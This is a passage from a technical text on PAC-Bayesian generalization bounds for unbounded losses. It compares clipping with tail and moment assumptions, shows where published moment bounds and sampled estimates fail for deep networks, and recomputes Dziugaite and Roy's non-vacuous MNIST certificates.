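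They use four versions of an image network with 1.8 million weights, evaluated on CIFAR-10, to illustrate what averaging can save. The last two columns below follow from their figures. The second moment is the variance plus the squared mean, and the margin is √(2M₂y) with y = 0.1003, as in the example above.

| Network | Test cross-entropy | Variance | Second moment | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
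| Ordinary training | 0.65 | 3.58 | 4.0 | 0.90 |
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 0.49 | 2.21 | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| Trained on random labels | 5.52 | 12.6 | 43 | 2.94 |
| All weights zero | 2.30 | 0 | 5.3 | 1.03 |

A ψ that covers all four networks must allow for the one trained on random labels, whose margin of 2.94 exceeds log 10 ≈ 2.30, the loss of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. If the posterior contains only networks like the second, averaging reduces the margin to 0.70. The last row shows how loose a bound based on the raw second moment can be, since a network with the same loss on every image has no sampling noise.

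With ψ_w inside the average, the best posterior for a fixed t multiplies the prior by exp( −(n−1)(tL̂(w) + ψ_w(t)) ). Unlike the Gibbs posterior, it also favours networks whose losses vary little.

Casado and colleagues propose replacing the unknown ψ_w with something computable, such as the size of the weights. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has length at most G, and the network with all weights zero has the same loss on every example. Then all losses of the network w lie within G‖w‖ of that value, and Hoeffding's lemma gives ψ_w(t) ≤ t²G²‖w‖²/2. The sub-Gaussian variance is G²‖w‖², so the bound contains a penalty on large weights that does not come from the prior. A linear classifier with bounded inputs satisfies the gradient condition, but a network with several layers does not, because the gradient for one layer grows with the weights of the others.

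### What happened in training

Zhang and colleagues tried to train a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by minimising two existing bounds for unbounded losses, one based on a sub-Gaussian assumption and one on a general ψ. The bounds were 5.17 and 5.08 and hardly decreased during training. Both were more than twice the network's test loss with random initial weights, which was 2.30.

They attribute this to the size of the constant that serves as v. The best exponent is t = √(2y/v), and the weight on the KL divergence in the training objective is 1/(tn). A large v therefore penalises the KL divergence more heavily and keeps the posterior near the prior. The weight for the third row of the table above is 4.2 times the weight for the second. Zhang and colleagues' own bound uses a constant that depends on the prior's variance.

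A network can still learn after such a start. When each run was followed by a second stage that dropped the bound and only reduced the training loss, the two tail-based methods reached test accuracies of 78% to 85% on three networks. Earlier results for three bounds on a clipped loss were within about one percentage point of these. The comparison is rough because the experimental procedures differed, but it provides no evidence that accepting an unbounded loss improved the trained network.

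### Clipping the loss or assuming a tail

Clipping replaces the loss ℓ with min(ℓ, a) for some level a. Dividing by a then gives a loss between 0 and 1, so the binary-kl bound applies with no assumption about tails. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues clipped the loss in their experiments by setting a floor of 10⁻⁵ on the predicted probabilities, which caps cross-entropy at about 11.5. The cap can also be built into the deployed network by mixing a small uniform probability into its predictions. Its cross-entropy then never exceeds a known limit, and the certificate covers the whole loss.

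Without a built-in cap, the test loss exceeds the clipped test loss by the average of ℓ − a over the examples where it is positive, counting the others as zero. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, bound this excess with a moment of the loss, developing a method from Alquier's doctoral thesis. For the second moment, (ℓ − 2a)² ≥ 0 rearranges to ℓ − a ≤ ℓ²/(4a), so the excess is at most M₂/(4a). With a limit on the p-th moment and a suitable a, they get a margin that shrinks as n^(−(p−1)/p) when the KL divergence stays fixed. That is the slow rate for p = 2 and approaches the fast rate as p grows. (They also propose setting losses above a to zero instead of to a. Their formula for the excess then omits a term, a times the probability that the loss exceeds a, so ordinary clipping is the safe choice.)

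For a numerical comparison, take n = 50,000, δ = 0.025, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats and a cross-entropy training loss of 0.1. Suppose that the posterior average of E[ℓ²] is at most 2.5, which is about its value for the second network in the earlier table.

| Method | Loss it bounds | Needs E[ℓ²] ≤ 2.5 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip at 11.5 | clipped | no | 1.44 |
| Clip at 2.5 | clipped | no | 0.47 |
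| Clip at 2.5 and add M₂/(4a) | full | yes | 0.72 |
| No clipping, margin √(2M₂y) | full | yes | 0.81 |
| The assumption alone, √M₂ | full | yes | 1.58 |

The last row uses the fact that a mean never exceeds the square root of the second moment. Assuming a second-moment bound M₂ therefore bounds the test loss before any training, and the more elaborate methods are useful only if they give a smaller bound.

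Clipping at 2.5 gives the lowest bound on the full loss because the binary kl bound tightens when the training loss is low, while √(2M₂y) does not depend on the training loss. Clipping also separates the part of the bound supported by the data from the part that rests on the assumed M₂. If M₂ were 10, the third bound would rise from 0.72 to 1.47, but the bound of 0.47 on the clipped loss would still hold. The level a must be fixed before seeing the data or chosen from a short grid fixed in advance, which loosens the bound by the usual small amount.

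A tail assumption works better than clipping when the loss stays close to a high mean. Suppose the training loss is 2.0 and outside knowledge, for example of the measurement noise in a regression problem, justifies a sub-Gaussian variance of 0.25. The tail-based bound is then 2.22. Clipping at 4 gives 2.85 even before adding the expected excess above 4, because the binary kl bound must also hold for a loss that takes only the values 0 and 4.

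For a classifier, I would clip, or rather build the cap into the network.

 For a regression, the choice depends on whether anyone can defend a value of v.

### What a finite sample cannot check

Suppose one example in a million has a squared error of 1,000,000. These examples add 1 to the test loss and 1,000,000 to the second moment. About 95% of training sets with 50,000 examples contain none of them, so neither the training loss nor the average squared loss on those sets reflects these errors. Estimating M₂ from data with a guarantee would require either a cap on the loss or a limit on a higher moment, which raises the same difficulty.

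Fitting the posterior to the training examples adds a second obstacle. Zhang and colleagues point out that these examples then no longer behave as independent draws for the posterior's networks, so their average squared loss is not a reliable estimate of E[ℓ²]. A bound by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues uses the squared training losses directly, but also contains the expected squared loss on fresh examples. Held-out data would remove the dependence, but rare examples would still be a problem.

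No one can test a condition on every weight vector. Casado and colleagues derive a bound from the assumption that ψ_w(t) is at most a constant times t² times the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They estimated both sides of this inequality on test images for three trained networks and found that a small constant was enough. This makes the assumption plausible for networks of this kind but does not guarantee it for the other networks to which a Gaussian posterior gives positive density. A cap on the loss, by contrast, holds for every weight vector and every input, and a reader can confirm it from the code.

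## Keeping high-norm weights rare enough under an unbounded loss

With an unbounded loss, the limit on the exponential moment depends on the weights, and its average over the prior becomes a separate term in the bound. Define

C(λ,π) = log E_π exp( nψ_w(λ/n) ),

where ψ_w is the log-moment generating function from the previous section. Markov's inequality and the change of measure then give, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior ρ,

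L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + C(λ,π) + log(1/δ) ) / λ.

C is finite only if the prior makes weights with huge losses rare enough. A smaller prior variance σ² lowers C but usually raises the KL divergence, so σ² now has to balance the two.

C does not depend on the posterior or the training data. Therefore, for a given prior and λ, the Gibbs posterior still minimises the bound, as Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression*. C does affect the choice of prior and λ, and the certificate we report.

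### A linear model in full

A linear model gives an input x the score w·x. Suppose the loss is g-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most g when the score changes by 1. The logistic and hinge losses have g = 1. Suppose also that the d coordinates of x are independent Gaussians with standard deviation τ and, for now, that every example has the same label.

Gat, Adi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Gradient Norm in PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, bound ψ_w by following how it grows with its exponent. Let

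F(α) = (1/α) log E exp(−αℓ(w,Z)).

As α approaches zero, F(α) approaches −L(w). Its slope is

F′(α) = Ent( exp(−αℓ) ) / ( α² E exp(−αℓ) ),

where Ent(Y) = E[Y log Y] − E[Y] log E[Y] is the entropy of a positive random variable Y. The Gaussian log-Sobolev inequality, which Leonard Gross proved in 1975, limits this entropy by the gradient of the function in the exponent:

Ent( exp f(x) ) ≤ (τ²/2) E[ ‖∇f(x)‖² exp f(x) ].

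Here f is −αℓ, and its gradient with respect to x has length at most αg‖w‖. The slope of F is therefore at most g²τ²‖w‖²/2. Integrating from 0 to t and using ψ_w(t) = t(L(w) + F(t)) gives

ψ_w(t) ≤ t²g²τ²‖w‖²/2.

Write κ for λ²g²τ²/n. With t = λ/n, the exponent nψ_w(λ/n) is at most κ‖w‖²/2. If the prior has centre zero and variance σ², the average of exp(κwᵢ²/2) over one weight is (1 − κσ²)^(−1/2), and the d weights are independent, so

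C(λ,π) ≤ −(d/2) log( 1 − λ²g²τ²σ²/n ).

The right-hand side is finite only when the prior variance σ² is below n/(λ²g²τ²), because at that value the exponential grows with ‖w‖ as fast as the prior density falls. This upper limit on σ² does not change with n if λ = √n, but it shrinks as 1/n if λ = n.

For a loss equal to g times the score, the formula is exact and the true moment is infinite beyond the limit. For a non-negative loss such as the hinge loss, the true moment is finite at every variance, because ψ_w(t) is at most tL(w) and L(w) grows only in proportion to ‖w‖. In this case, the formula gives no information beyond the limit.

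### Balancing the moment against the KL divergence

For example, if d = 100, n = 10,000, gτ = 1 and λ = 100, then κ = 1, σ² must be below 1, and C is at most −50 log(1 − σ²). If the posterior's mean has norm 2 and its covariance equals the prior's, the KL divergence is 2/σ².

| Prior variance σ² | C (nats) | KL (nats) | (C + KL)/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 200 | 2.01 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 | 40 | 0.43 |
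| 0.18 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 115 | 2.2 | 1.17 |
| 1 or more | infinite | 2.0 or less | infinite |

The best variance σ² is about 0.18, although minimising the KL divergence alone would mean making σ² as large as possible. With δ = 0.05, the confidence term adds another 0.03 to the gap of 0.21.

The table leaves out the training loss. At σ² = 0.18 the posterior's noise has a typical length of 4.2, twice the length of its mean, so the randomised model would predict mostly from noise. A useful posterior needs a smaller variance s² of its own. Write D for the norm of its mean. Minimising C plus the KL divergence over σ² then gives

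1/σ² = 1/(s² + D²/d) + κ.

The best σ² for the KL divergence alone was s² + D²/d. The unbounded loss adds κ to its reciprocal, which always keeps σ² below the limit 1/κ. At this variance,

C + KL = (d/2) log( 1 + D²/(ds²) ) + κ(ds² + D²)/2.

The first term is the smallest KL divergence from before. The second is κ/2 times the average squared norm of the posterior's weights.

With s² = 0.01 and D = 2, the noise has length 1. The best σ² is 0.048, the total is 83 nats and the gap is 0.83. That λ is now too small, and raising it to 567 lowers the gap to 0.28, although the limit on σ² falls to 0.031 and the best σ² to 0.019. λ and σ² are therefore best searched together, on a grid of pairs fixed in advance.

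Moving the prior's centre from zero to the initial weights w₀ also raises the limit on C. The KL divergence then depends on the distance from w₀, but the spread of the losses still depends on the distance from zero. The increase is κ‖w₀‖²/(2(1 − κσ²)), which is about 15 nats when κ = 1, σ² = 0.18 and ‖w₀‖ = 5.

### Squared error

Squared error grows faster than a Lipschitz loss, and the limit on σ² then applies to the true moment. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* works this out for Gaussian inputs and labels y = w\*·x + e, where e is Gaussian noise with variance σₑ². The test loss of w is

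v_w = τ²‖w − w\*‖² + σₑ².

Each prediction error is Gaussian with variance v_w, so the sum of the squared errors follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, whose exponential moment has a known formula. The result is exact:

C(λ,π) = log E_π [ exp(λv_w) / (1 + 2λv_w/n)^(n/2) ].

The numerator grows exponentially in ‖w‖², while the denominator grows only as a power of ‖w‖, so the average is finite only when σ² is below 1/(2λτ²).

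*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* had used only the numerator. That gives the same limit on σ², but it leaves a term in the bound at least as large as the prior's average test loss, however many examples there are. With the denominator included, C tends to zero as n grows with λ fixed. (When Shalaeva and colleagues restate the older bound, they multiply ‖w\*‖² by an extra factor of σ².)

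They also let λ grow with n, so that the whole bound converges to the true loss. To do this, they replace the exact formula for C with the simpler bound C ≤ log E_π exp(2λ²v_w²/n). But v_w² contains the fourth power of ‖w‖, so this expectation is infinite under every Gaussian prior. The expectation in the exact formula also becomes infinite once λ reaches 1/(2τ²σ²), so the prior variance σ² must shrink as λ grows.

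### Averaging over the prior too early

The older paper sets λ = n, which conflicts with this limit. Its proof averages the exponential over the prior for a single example and then multiplies n such averages. This is invalid because all n examples share one draw of the weights, rather than each having its own. The nth power therefore belongs inside the average over the prior, and by Jensen's inequality, moving it outside can only make the result smaller.

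In the paper's experiment, d = 20, σ² = 0.01, and the loss is a quarter of the squared error plus a constant. The bound's term for the moment is 0.14 at every sample size from 10 to a million. With the power inside the average, the term is 0.22 at n = 100 and 1.44 at n = 190, and the moment is infinite from n = 200 onwards. The plotted values may still lie above the true loss, but the proof does not show that they are bounds for larger samples.

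Zhang and colleagues take the same step. They look for a constant K that satisfies

E_π exp( ψ_w(t) ) ≤ exp(t²K)

for every t in a chosen interval, and they let K vary with the prior's variance. This avoids the large constants that had stalled training with the older bounds. With the new bound and the same two-stage procedure, the three networks reached test accuracies of 85.5%, 88.3% and 87.6% on CIFAR-10, roughly 2 to 7 percentage points more than before. These figures support the method as a way to train networks, but they are not certificates.

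The inequality for K covers a single example, but the proof uses exp(nt²K) as the bound for all n examples. In the linear model above, this shortcut replaces −(d/2) log(1 − κσ²) with −(nd/2) log(1 − κσ²/n). It gives 9.0 nats instead of 9.9 at σ² = 0.18, 45 instead of 115 at σ² = 0.9, and 200 instead of infinity at σ² = 4.

The error is larger at the exponents used in training. Zhang and colleagues take t between 0.5 and 10 and search prior variances up to e², or about 7.4. For a linear model with gτ = 1 and 50,000 examples, σ² must be below 0.00008 when t = 0.5, but the shortcut allows any value below 4. Replacing nt²K with C repairs the proof, but C is much harder to keep small.

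### A loss range that depends on the weights

Another approach gives each network its own finite range of losses. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the assumption in *PAC-Bayes unleashed*, a 2021 paper by Haddouche and colleagues: for each w, the loss never exceeds some number R(w). Hoeffding's lemma then gives

C(λ,π) ≤ log E_π exp( λ²R(w)²/(8n) ).

Suppose the loss at weights w lies between 0 and R(w) = B‖w‖ + c. Under a Gaussian prior with variance σ² per weight, the expectation of exp(λ²R(w)²/(8n)) is finite only when σ² is below 4n/(λ²B²). If λ = n^β, this upper limit on the variance scales as n^(1−2β).

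Zhang and colleagues object that cross-entropy does not satisfy the assumption without further restrictions on the inputs and the model. Bounded inputs, such as pixel values, give each fixed network a finite range, but in a network with several layers R(w) grows much faster than ‖w‖.

### Recomputing the constant for linear classifiers

Gat and colleagues apply the log-Sobolev argument to linear classifiers with k classes and kd weights. They prove that C is at most kd log √(4/3), or about 0.144kd nats, for any λ up to √n/(4gτσ).

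The Gaussian integral in their proof contains an extra factor of 4. At the largest λ allowed, κσ² is 1/16, so the correct limit is (kd/2) log(16/15), or about 0.032kd. With the 10 classes and 784 pixels of MNIST, that is 253 nats instead of 1,128. The printed constant is valid but loose, and would also cover a λ twice as large. The factor is probably left over from an earlier version of the work, *On the generalization of bayesian deep nets for multi-class classification* (Adi, Nemcovsky and colleagues, 2020), which used a log-Sobolev inequality with a constant four times as large.

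The theorem also needs an assumption about labels, because the log-Sobolev inequality only controls how the loss varies with the input for a given label. For example, if a classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 for every input, its loss has zero gradient with respect to the input but depends strongly on the label. Gat and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the average of exp(−αℓ) is the same for every label and every weight vector.

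As a check, they measured the loss per label for ten image-network architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found a standard deviation across labels of at most 0.022 around a mean of 4.605. But 4.605 is log 100, the loss of a network that gives 100 classes equal probability, and such a network automatically has the same loss on every label. The check therefore provides little evidence about trained networks, or about the large weights that dominate C.

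### Why depth makes the moment infinite

In a ReLU network with H layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by a factor a > 0 multiplies the outputs by a^H. If the network ranks a wrong class above the correct one, the cross-entropy is at least the difference between their scores. The losses on misclassified examples, and therefore L(w), grow at least in proportion to a^H.

Small losses elsewhere cannot offset this growth. Suppose the network classifies a fraction p of examples correctly. With k classes, its loss on those examples is at most log k, so the average of exp(−tℓ) is at least p·exp(−t log k). This gives

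nψ_w(λ/n) ≥ λL(w) − n log(1/p) − λ log k.

The last two terms stay constant as a grows, because scaling all the weights leaves the predicted classes unchanged. The logarithm of the Gaussian density falls only as a², so once H is 3 or more, the exponential grows faster than the density shrinks, at every variance, however small, and for every λ > 0. Nearby weight vectors behave similarly, so the same growth occurs across a region with positive prior probability, and C is infinite.

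Many published formulas diverge even earlier, because they replace ψ_w with a multiple of the squared range or squared gradient, which doubles the power of a. The table compares the two for cross-entropy under a Gaussian prior.

| Layers of weights | True moment C | Formula with a squared range or gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | finite at every σ² | finite for small enough σ² |
| 2 | finite for small enough σ² | infinite at every σ² |
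| 3 or more | infinite at every σ² | infinite at every σ² |

Squared error doubles the powers again. The true moment is then finite for one layer only if σ² is below some limit, as in linear regression, and is infinite for two or more layers.

Gat and colleagues offer two results for deep networks. The first limits C to λ²e^bGτ²/(2n), where b limits the test loss and G limits the average squared gradient for every possible w. No such numbers exist for an ordinary network with unrestricted weights, and Gat and colleagues themselves call the result more theoretical than practical. The second allows both quantities to depend on w:

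C(λ,π) ≤ log E_π exp( λ²τ² e^(L(w)) E‖∇ₓℓ‖² / (2n) ).

Because L(w) appears in an exponential inside another exponential, this average is infinite under every Gaussian prior, even for a linear classifier.

### Small samples of an infinite average

Researchers nevertheless report small values of these moments, which they estimate by averaging over weights drawn from the prior. An example with a single weight shows how this can happen. Suppose w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the exponent is |w|³. A sampled average gives log E exp(|w|³) ≈ 0.0016. The true value is infinite, because |w|³ is larger than w²/(2σ²) = 50w² once |w| exceeds 50. Sampling misses this because such a weight is at least 500 standard deviations from the mean, and the probability of drawing one is about exp(−125,000).

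Sampling can also badly underestimate the moment when it is finite. In the linear example at σ² = 0.9, the formula gives exactly 115 nats for a loss equal to g times the score. A thousand draws from the prior would typically give an estimate of about 60 nats, and a million draws about 70. Typical draws have a norm of 9.5, but the draws that dominate the average have a norm of about 30 and a prior probability of around exp(−335).

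Adi and colleagues first tried to sample C directly on MNIST, with a prior variance of 0.1. The calculation failed for λ above about 25, or above about 5 for a linear model, but they needed λ to be at least √n, or about 245. They attribute the failure to numerical overflow, since exp(λL(w)) becomes too large to store while exp(−λL̂(w)) vanishes. Adding the exponents before exponentiating would avoid the overflow, but it would not supply the missing draws.

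They therefore sampled their gradient formula instead. The table shows some of the results at λ = √n.

| Layers of weights | σ² = 0.05 | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 0.3 | σ² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.115 | 16.95 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.041 | 62.73 | infinite |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.004 | infinite | infinite |

The true value is infinite in every cell. The small numbers reflect typical draws from the prior, whose gradients nearly vanish in deeper networks. For three layers, the jump from 0.041 to 62.73 when the variance triples is a sign that a few large draws have started to dominate.

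The same problem affects Gat and colleagues' comparison of complete bounds. Their bound gives 0.04 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, while the best older bound they tested gives 0.41 on MNIST. The two low figures rely on a sampled value of an average that is infinite, so they are not guaranteed bounds.

A network with a small sampled moment can still perform poorly. Among four versions of an image network, the one with the smallest sampled moment, 0.01, had a test loss of 2.302, the loss it would get by assigning equal probability to each of ten classes. Gat and colleagues explain that vanishing gradients had prevented it from learning.

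Zhang and colleagues also estimate K by sampling at a grid of prior variances and interpolating between the results. They argue that this is easier than averaging over the posterior, because weights drawn from the prior are independent of the training data. That independence removes one source of bias, but the sample can still miss the rare large weights. Their sampled K is much smaller than the limit they derive from the second moment, and missing these weights may explain part of the difference.

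An estimate is suspect if it keeps rising as the number of draws increases, or if a single draw supplies much of the total. An estimate with neither problem can still be unreliable, as in the example with |w|³.

### Making the moment finite

One remedy is to truncate the prior by setting its density to zero beyond some radius and renormalising. In the single-weight example, truncating at ten standard deviations reduces C from infinity to 0.0016 nats. The posterior density must also be zero beyond the radius, or its KL divergence from the prior would be infinite. For any posterior within the radius, truncation slightly lowers the KL divergence, because renormalising raises the prior density there.

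Truncation guarantees a finite C, but a certificate also needs a proven value. Suppose that nψ_w(λ/n) is at most M everywhere inside the radius, and that it stays below a much smaller level u, fixed in advance, in all of N draws from the prior. With confidence 1 − β, the weights above that level then have a prior probability of at most log(1/β)/N, and so

C ≤ log( e^u + e^M log(1/β)/N ).

With a million draws and β = 0.01, sampling can lower the worst-case bound M by at most about 12 nats. For a deep network, M may be in the thousands, so the certificate has to rely on a bound derived mathematically rather than on sampling.

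Restricting the weights inside the network has a similar effect and leaves the Gaussian prior and posterior unchanged. For example, the network can scale down any layer whose operator norm (the largest factor by which it stretches an input) exceeds 2. With three layers and inputs of length at most 10, the output has length at most 80, and the cross-entropy for ten classes is at most about 115. At λ = √n, Hoeffding's lemma then limits C to 115²/8, or about 1,650 nats. With 50,000 examples, that adds 7.4 to the bound, far more than the loss of a network that guesses.

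Normalising the last hidden layer works better. If the vector of its h outputs has Euclidean norm √h, the range of the loss is at most log k + √(2h)‖W‖. W contains only the last layer's weights, so the prior variance of the other layers doesn't affect this limit. For the last layer, Hoeffding's lemma requires the prior variance σ² to be below 2n/(λ²h), which is 0.0039 for h = 512 and λ = √n.

A third remedy gives the prior thinner tails. Let ψ̄_w be a known upper limit on ψ_w(λ/n), and define a new prior π′ proportional to π(w) exp(−nψ̄_w). The normalising constants cancel when we add the two terms:

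KL(ρ‖π′) + C(λ,π′) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + E_ρ[ nψ̄_w ].

The average is now over the posterior instead of the prior. If ψ̄_w grows only as a power of the weights, that average is finite for a Gaussian posterior at any depth, and we never have to compute π′. In the linear model π′ is again Gaussian, which gives the rule of adding κ to the reciprocal of the variance. Casado and colleagues' bound has the same form, with an extra log n because it lets us choose λ afterwards. We still need to find a ψ̄_w that we can prove.

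Capping the loss avoids that difficulty. If the loss lies between 0 and a, C is at most λ²a²/(8n) for every prior and every depth. At λ = √n, the cap of 11.5 from the previous section limits C to 16.5 nats, a hundredth of the figure for the restricted three-layer network. The choice of σ² then depends only on the KL divergence and the training loss, as it did for losses between 0 and 1.

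## Fitting the posterior and computing the certificate

The remaining steps are to find a Gaussian posterior with a low training loss and a small KL divergence from the prior, and then to evaluate its bound correctly. A mistake in the evaluation can make the certificate invalid, while a poor search only makes it looser.

### Measuring one weight at a time

In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), Langford and Caruana built a Gaussian posterior centred on the weights of a trained network, with a separate variance for each weight. For each weight, they searched for the noise variance that raised the training error by a fixed amount, 1% or 5%, with all other weights held fixed. Adding noise to every weight at once raises the error much more, so they then shrank all the variances by a common factor until the total increase equalled the same fixed amount.

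Their networks had two hidden units. One experiment used 100 examples of an artificial problem in which only one of 25 inputs depended on the label, and another used 200 examples from the ADULT census dataset. The bounds were non-vacuous, and two to three orders of magnitude below the best bound they could compute for the network without noise. They also tried using the bound to decide when to stop training. It was lowest after about 12,000 example presentations on both problems, whereas the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on one and 18,000 on the other.

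The method does not scale to large networks. As Dziugaite and Roy explain, a single weight in such a network often has a negligible effect on the training error, so testing weights in isolation does not reveal which ones matter more. The amount of computation is also a problem, since a network with 471,000 weights needs 471,000 separate searches.

### The procedure

Dziugaite and Roy fitted all the variances together by gradient descent on the bound. Before looking at the data, the user draws the initial weights w₀, centres the prior on them, and fixes the grid for σ², the failure probabilities δ and δ′, and the number of draws N.

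1. Train the network from w₀ in the ordinary way.

2. Centre the posterior on the trained weights m, and give each weight its own standard deviation sᵢ.

3. Replace the error rate with a differentiable surrogate. Dziugaite and Roy used the logistic loss divided by log 2, which is never below the error rate.

4. At each step, draw standard Gaussian noise ξ, set wᵢ = mᵢ + sᵢξᵢ for every weight, and take a gradient step on the surrogate loss at w plus √(K/2). The step adjusts m, s and σ² together.

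5. Round σ² to a value on the grid.

6. Draw N fresh networks from the fitted posterior and average their error rates on the training set. Call the average L̂_N.

7. Correct for the sampling by computing q = kl⁻¹( L̂_N, log(2/δ′)/N ).

8. Report kl⁻¹(q, K), which bounds the randomised network's test error with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′.

Dziugaite and Roy used the older constants in the binary-kl bound, so with j for the index of the grid value their K is

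K = ( KL(ρ‖π) + 2 log j + log( π²n/(6δ) ) ) / (n − 1),

where π² is the square of the number 3.14159…, not of the prior.

Step 4 does the work of the old sensitivity analysis. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the surrogate loss with respect to weight i at the noisy weights. The loss then contributes gᵢ to the gradient for mᵢ and gᵢξᵢ to the gradient for sᵢ. Averaged over the noise, gᵢξᵢ equals sᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the second derivative of the noise-averaged loss with respect to mᵢ. The KL divergence has derivative sᵢ/σ² − 1/sᵢ. If the objective charges 1/λ per nat, the two balance when

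1/sᵢ² = 1/σ² + λhᵢ.

A weight with a strong effect on the loss gets less noise, while one with no effect keeps the prior's variance, and its noise adds nothing to the bound. Unlike the search over single weights, this method measures each weight's effect while all the others are noisy too. For the square-root objective, λ is about 4n times the current margin √(K/2), the same relation as for the best λ in Catoni's bound.

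In code, one optimises log sᵢ to keep sᵢ positive. Dziugaite and Roy start each variance at |wᵢ| in their text, but their pseudocode mistakenly sets the logarithm of the standard deviation to |wᵢ|, which would make every starting variance at least 1. The logarithm should start at ½ log|wᵢ|.

Ordinary training took 20 passes over the data, while fitting the posterior took 200,000 steps, each of which used all the training images. García-Pérez and colleagues later fitted a posterior in 100 passes of stochastic gradient descent, starting it at the prior instead of at trained weights.

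### Correcting for the sampling

Once the posterior is fixed, the error rates of N fresh draws are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean L̂(ρ). The binary-kl inequality for a single fixed network therefore gives an upper limit q on L̂(ρ), with the N draws replacing the n examples. Because kl⁻¹ increases with its first argument, q can safely replace L̂(ρ) in the bound. The draws used during fitting cannot be reused here because the posterior depends on them.

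The table shows how N affects the certificate for Dziugaite and Roy's network with one hidden layer of 600 units. They used 150,000 draws and δ′ = 0.01, and reported a training error of 0.028 including the correction, so the sampled average must have been about 0.0266. K was about 0.094.

| Draws N | Corrected training error q | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.194 |
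| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.169 |
| 150,000 | 0.028 | 0.161 |

When Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues used 150,000 draws, a full run took about 110 hours, compared with 25 minutes without sampling. They skipped sampling during the hyperparameter search and used it only for the final certificates.

Langford and Caruana's version of the correction takes much less computation. It draws a network and a single random training example, records whether the network gets that example wrong, and repeats. Each trial gives an error with probability L̂(ρ), so the same formula applies with N as the number of trials. Thus 150,000 single predictions get the same correction as 150,000 passes over 55,000 images. The full passes give a steadier average, but the binary-kl correction does not take this into account.

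Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, found that the error rates of networks drawn from one posterior had a variance of at most about 0.0003. With a variance that small, an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance, would add about 0.002 after 10,000 draws, compared with 0.006 for the binary kl in the table.

Kim and colleagues leave the correction out of their main results, which average just 10 draws. They merged several versions of a large pretrained model by learning a few mixing weights from 100 examples, and put the Gaussian posterior on those mixing weights. The Hoeffding correction they state would add 0.48 to the training error at δ′ = 0.01, making most of their bounds vacuous or nearly so. A small observed variance across the ten draws is reassuring but does not replace the correction. They later re-evaluated one merging method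 with 1,000 draws, for which the correction is 0.048, and those bounds stay below 1.

### The first bounds for large networks

Dziugaite and Roy tested their method on 55,000 MNIST images, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They allowed a failure probability of δ = 0.025 for the PAC-Bayes bound and 0.01 for the Monte Carlo estimate of the training error, so each reported bound holds with probability at least 0.965. The errors below are for the randomised networks.

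| Hidden layers | Weights | KL (nats) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| Two of 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.170 |
| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.201 |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 1.352 |

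The top row is easy to recompute. If σ² ended near its starting value of e⁻⁶, the grid index j is about 370 and 2 log j is 11.8. The other logarithm is 15.1, so

K = (5,144 + 11.8 + 15.1) / 54,999 = 0.0940.

Inverting the binary kl at a training error of 0.028 gives the reported bound of 0.161. Pinsker's form, which was the training objective, would have given 0.028 + √0.047, or 0.245.

A KL divergence of 5,144 nats is only 0.011 nats per weight, so most weights must have stayed close to their initial values and kept a variance close to the prior's. The largest network has five times as many weights but only 1.7 times the KL divergence, so the bound grows slowly with network size, while the test error hardly changes.

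These were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples, but they were weak certificates. For the same randomised network, a held-out bound computed from the 10,000 test images would have been about 0.04, only about 0.005 above the measured test error.

For random labels, the reported 1.352 is the square-root term alone, without the training error. Exact inversion gives 0.989, which is equally useless, since a coin flip is wrong half the time. Setting the posterior equal to the prior would have made the KL divergence zero and the bound about 0.52. Gradient descent started from a network that had memorised the labels and did not reach this better posterior, even after 500,000 steps.

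Fitting also moves the centre of the posterior, so the bound may no longer concern the network that ordinary training found. Dziugaite and Roy tested this by drawing 10,000 weight vectors from each posterior and measuring distances from the centre in units of each weight's standard deviation. With true labels, every draw lay further from the centre than the originally trained weights did. This test is weak because a typical draw in 471,000 dimensions is about 686 standard deviations from the centre, so the trained weights pass if they differ from the centre by less than about one standard deviation per weight on average.

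### Later experiments with data-free priors

García-Pérez and colleagues used the same kind of prior on ten-class MNIST, with a random centre and a standard deviation σ between 0.02 and 0.08. Their networks had two hidden layers of 600 units each. They compared three training objectives: the quadratic form, the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin form, and the exact gradient of the inverted binary kl. All three used a capped cross-entropy as the surrogate, and the certificates below are for the error rate.

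| Objective | Certificate | KL/n | Training error | Test error, randomised | Test error, centre of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.425 | 0.033 | 0.301 | 0.292 | 0.141 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.335 | 0.065 | 0.174 | 0.163 | 0.096 |
| Exact gradient | 0.356 | 0.052 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.110 |

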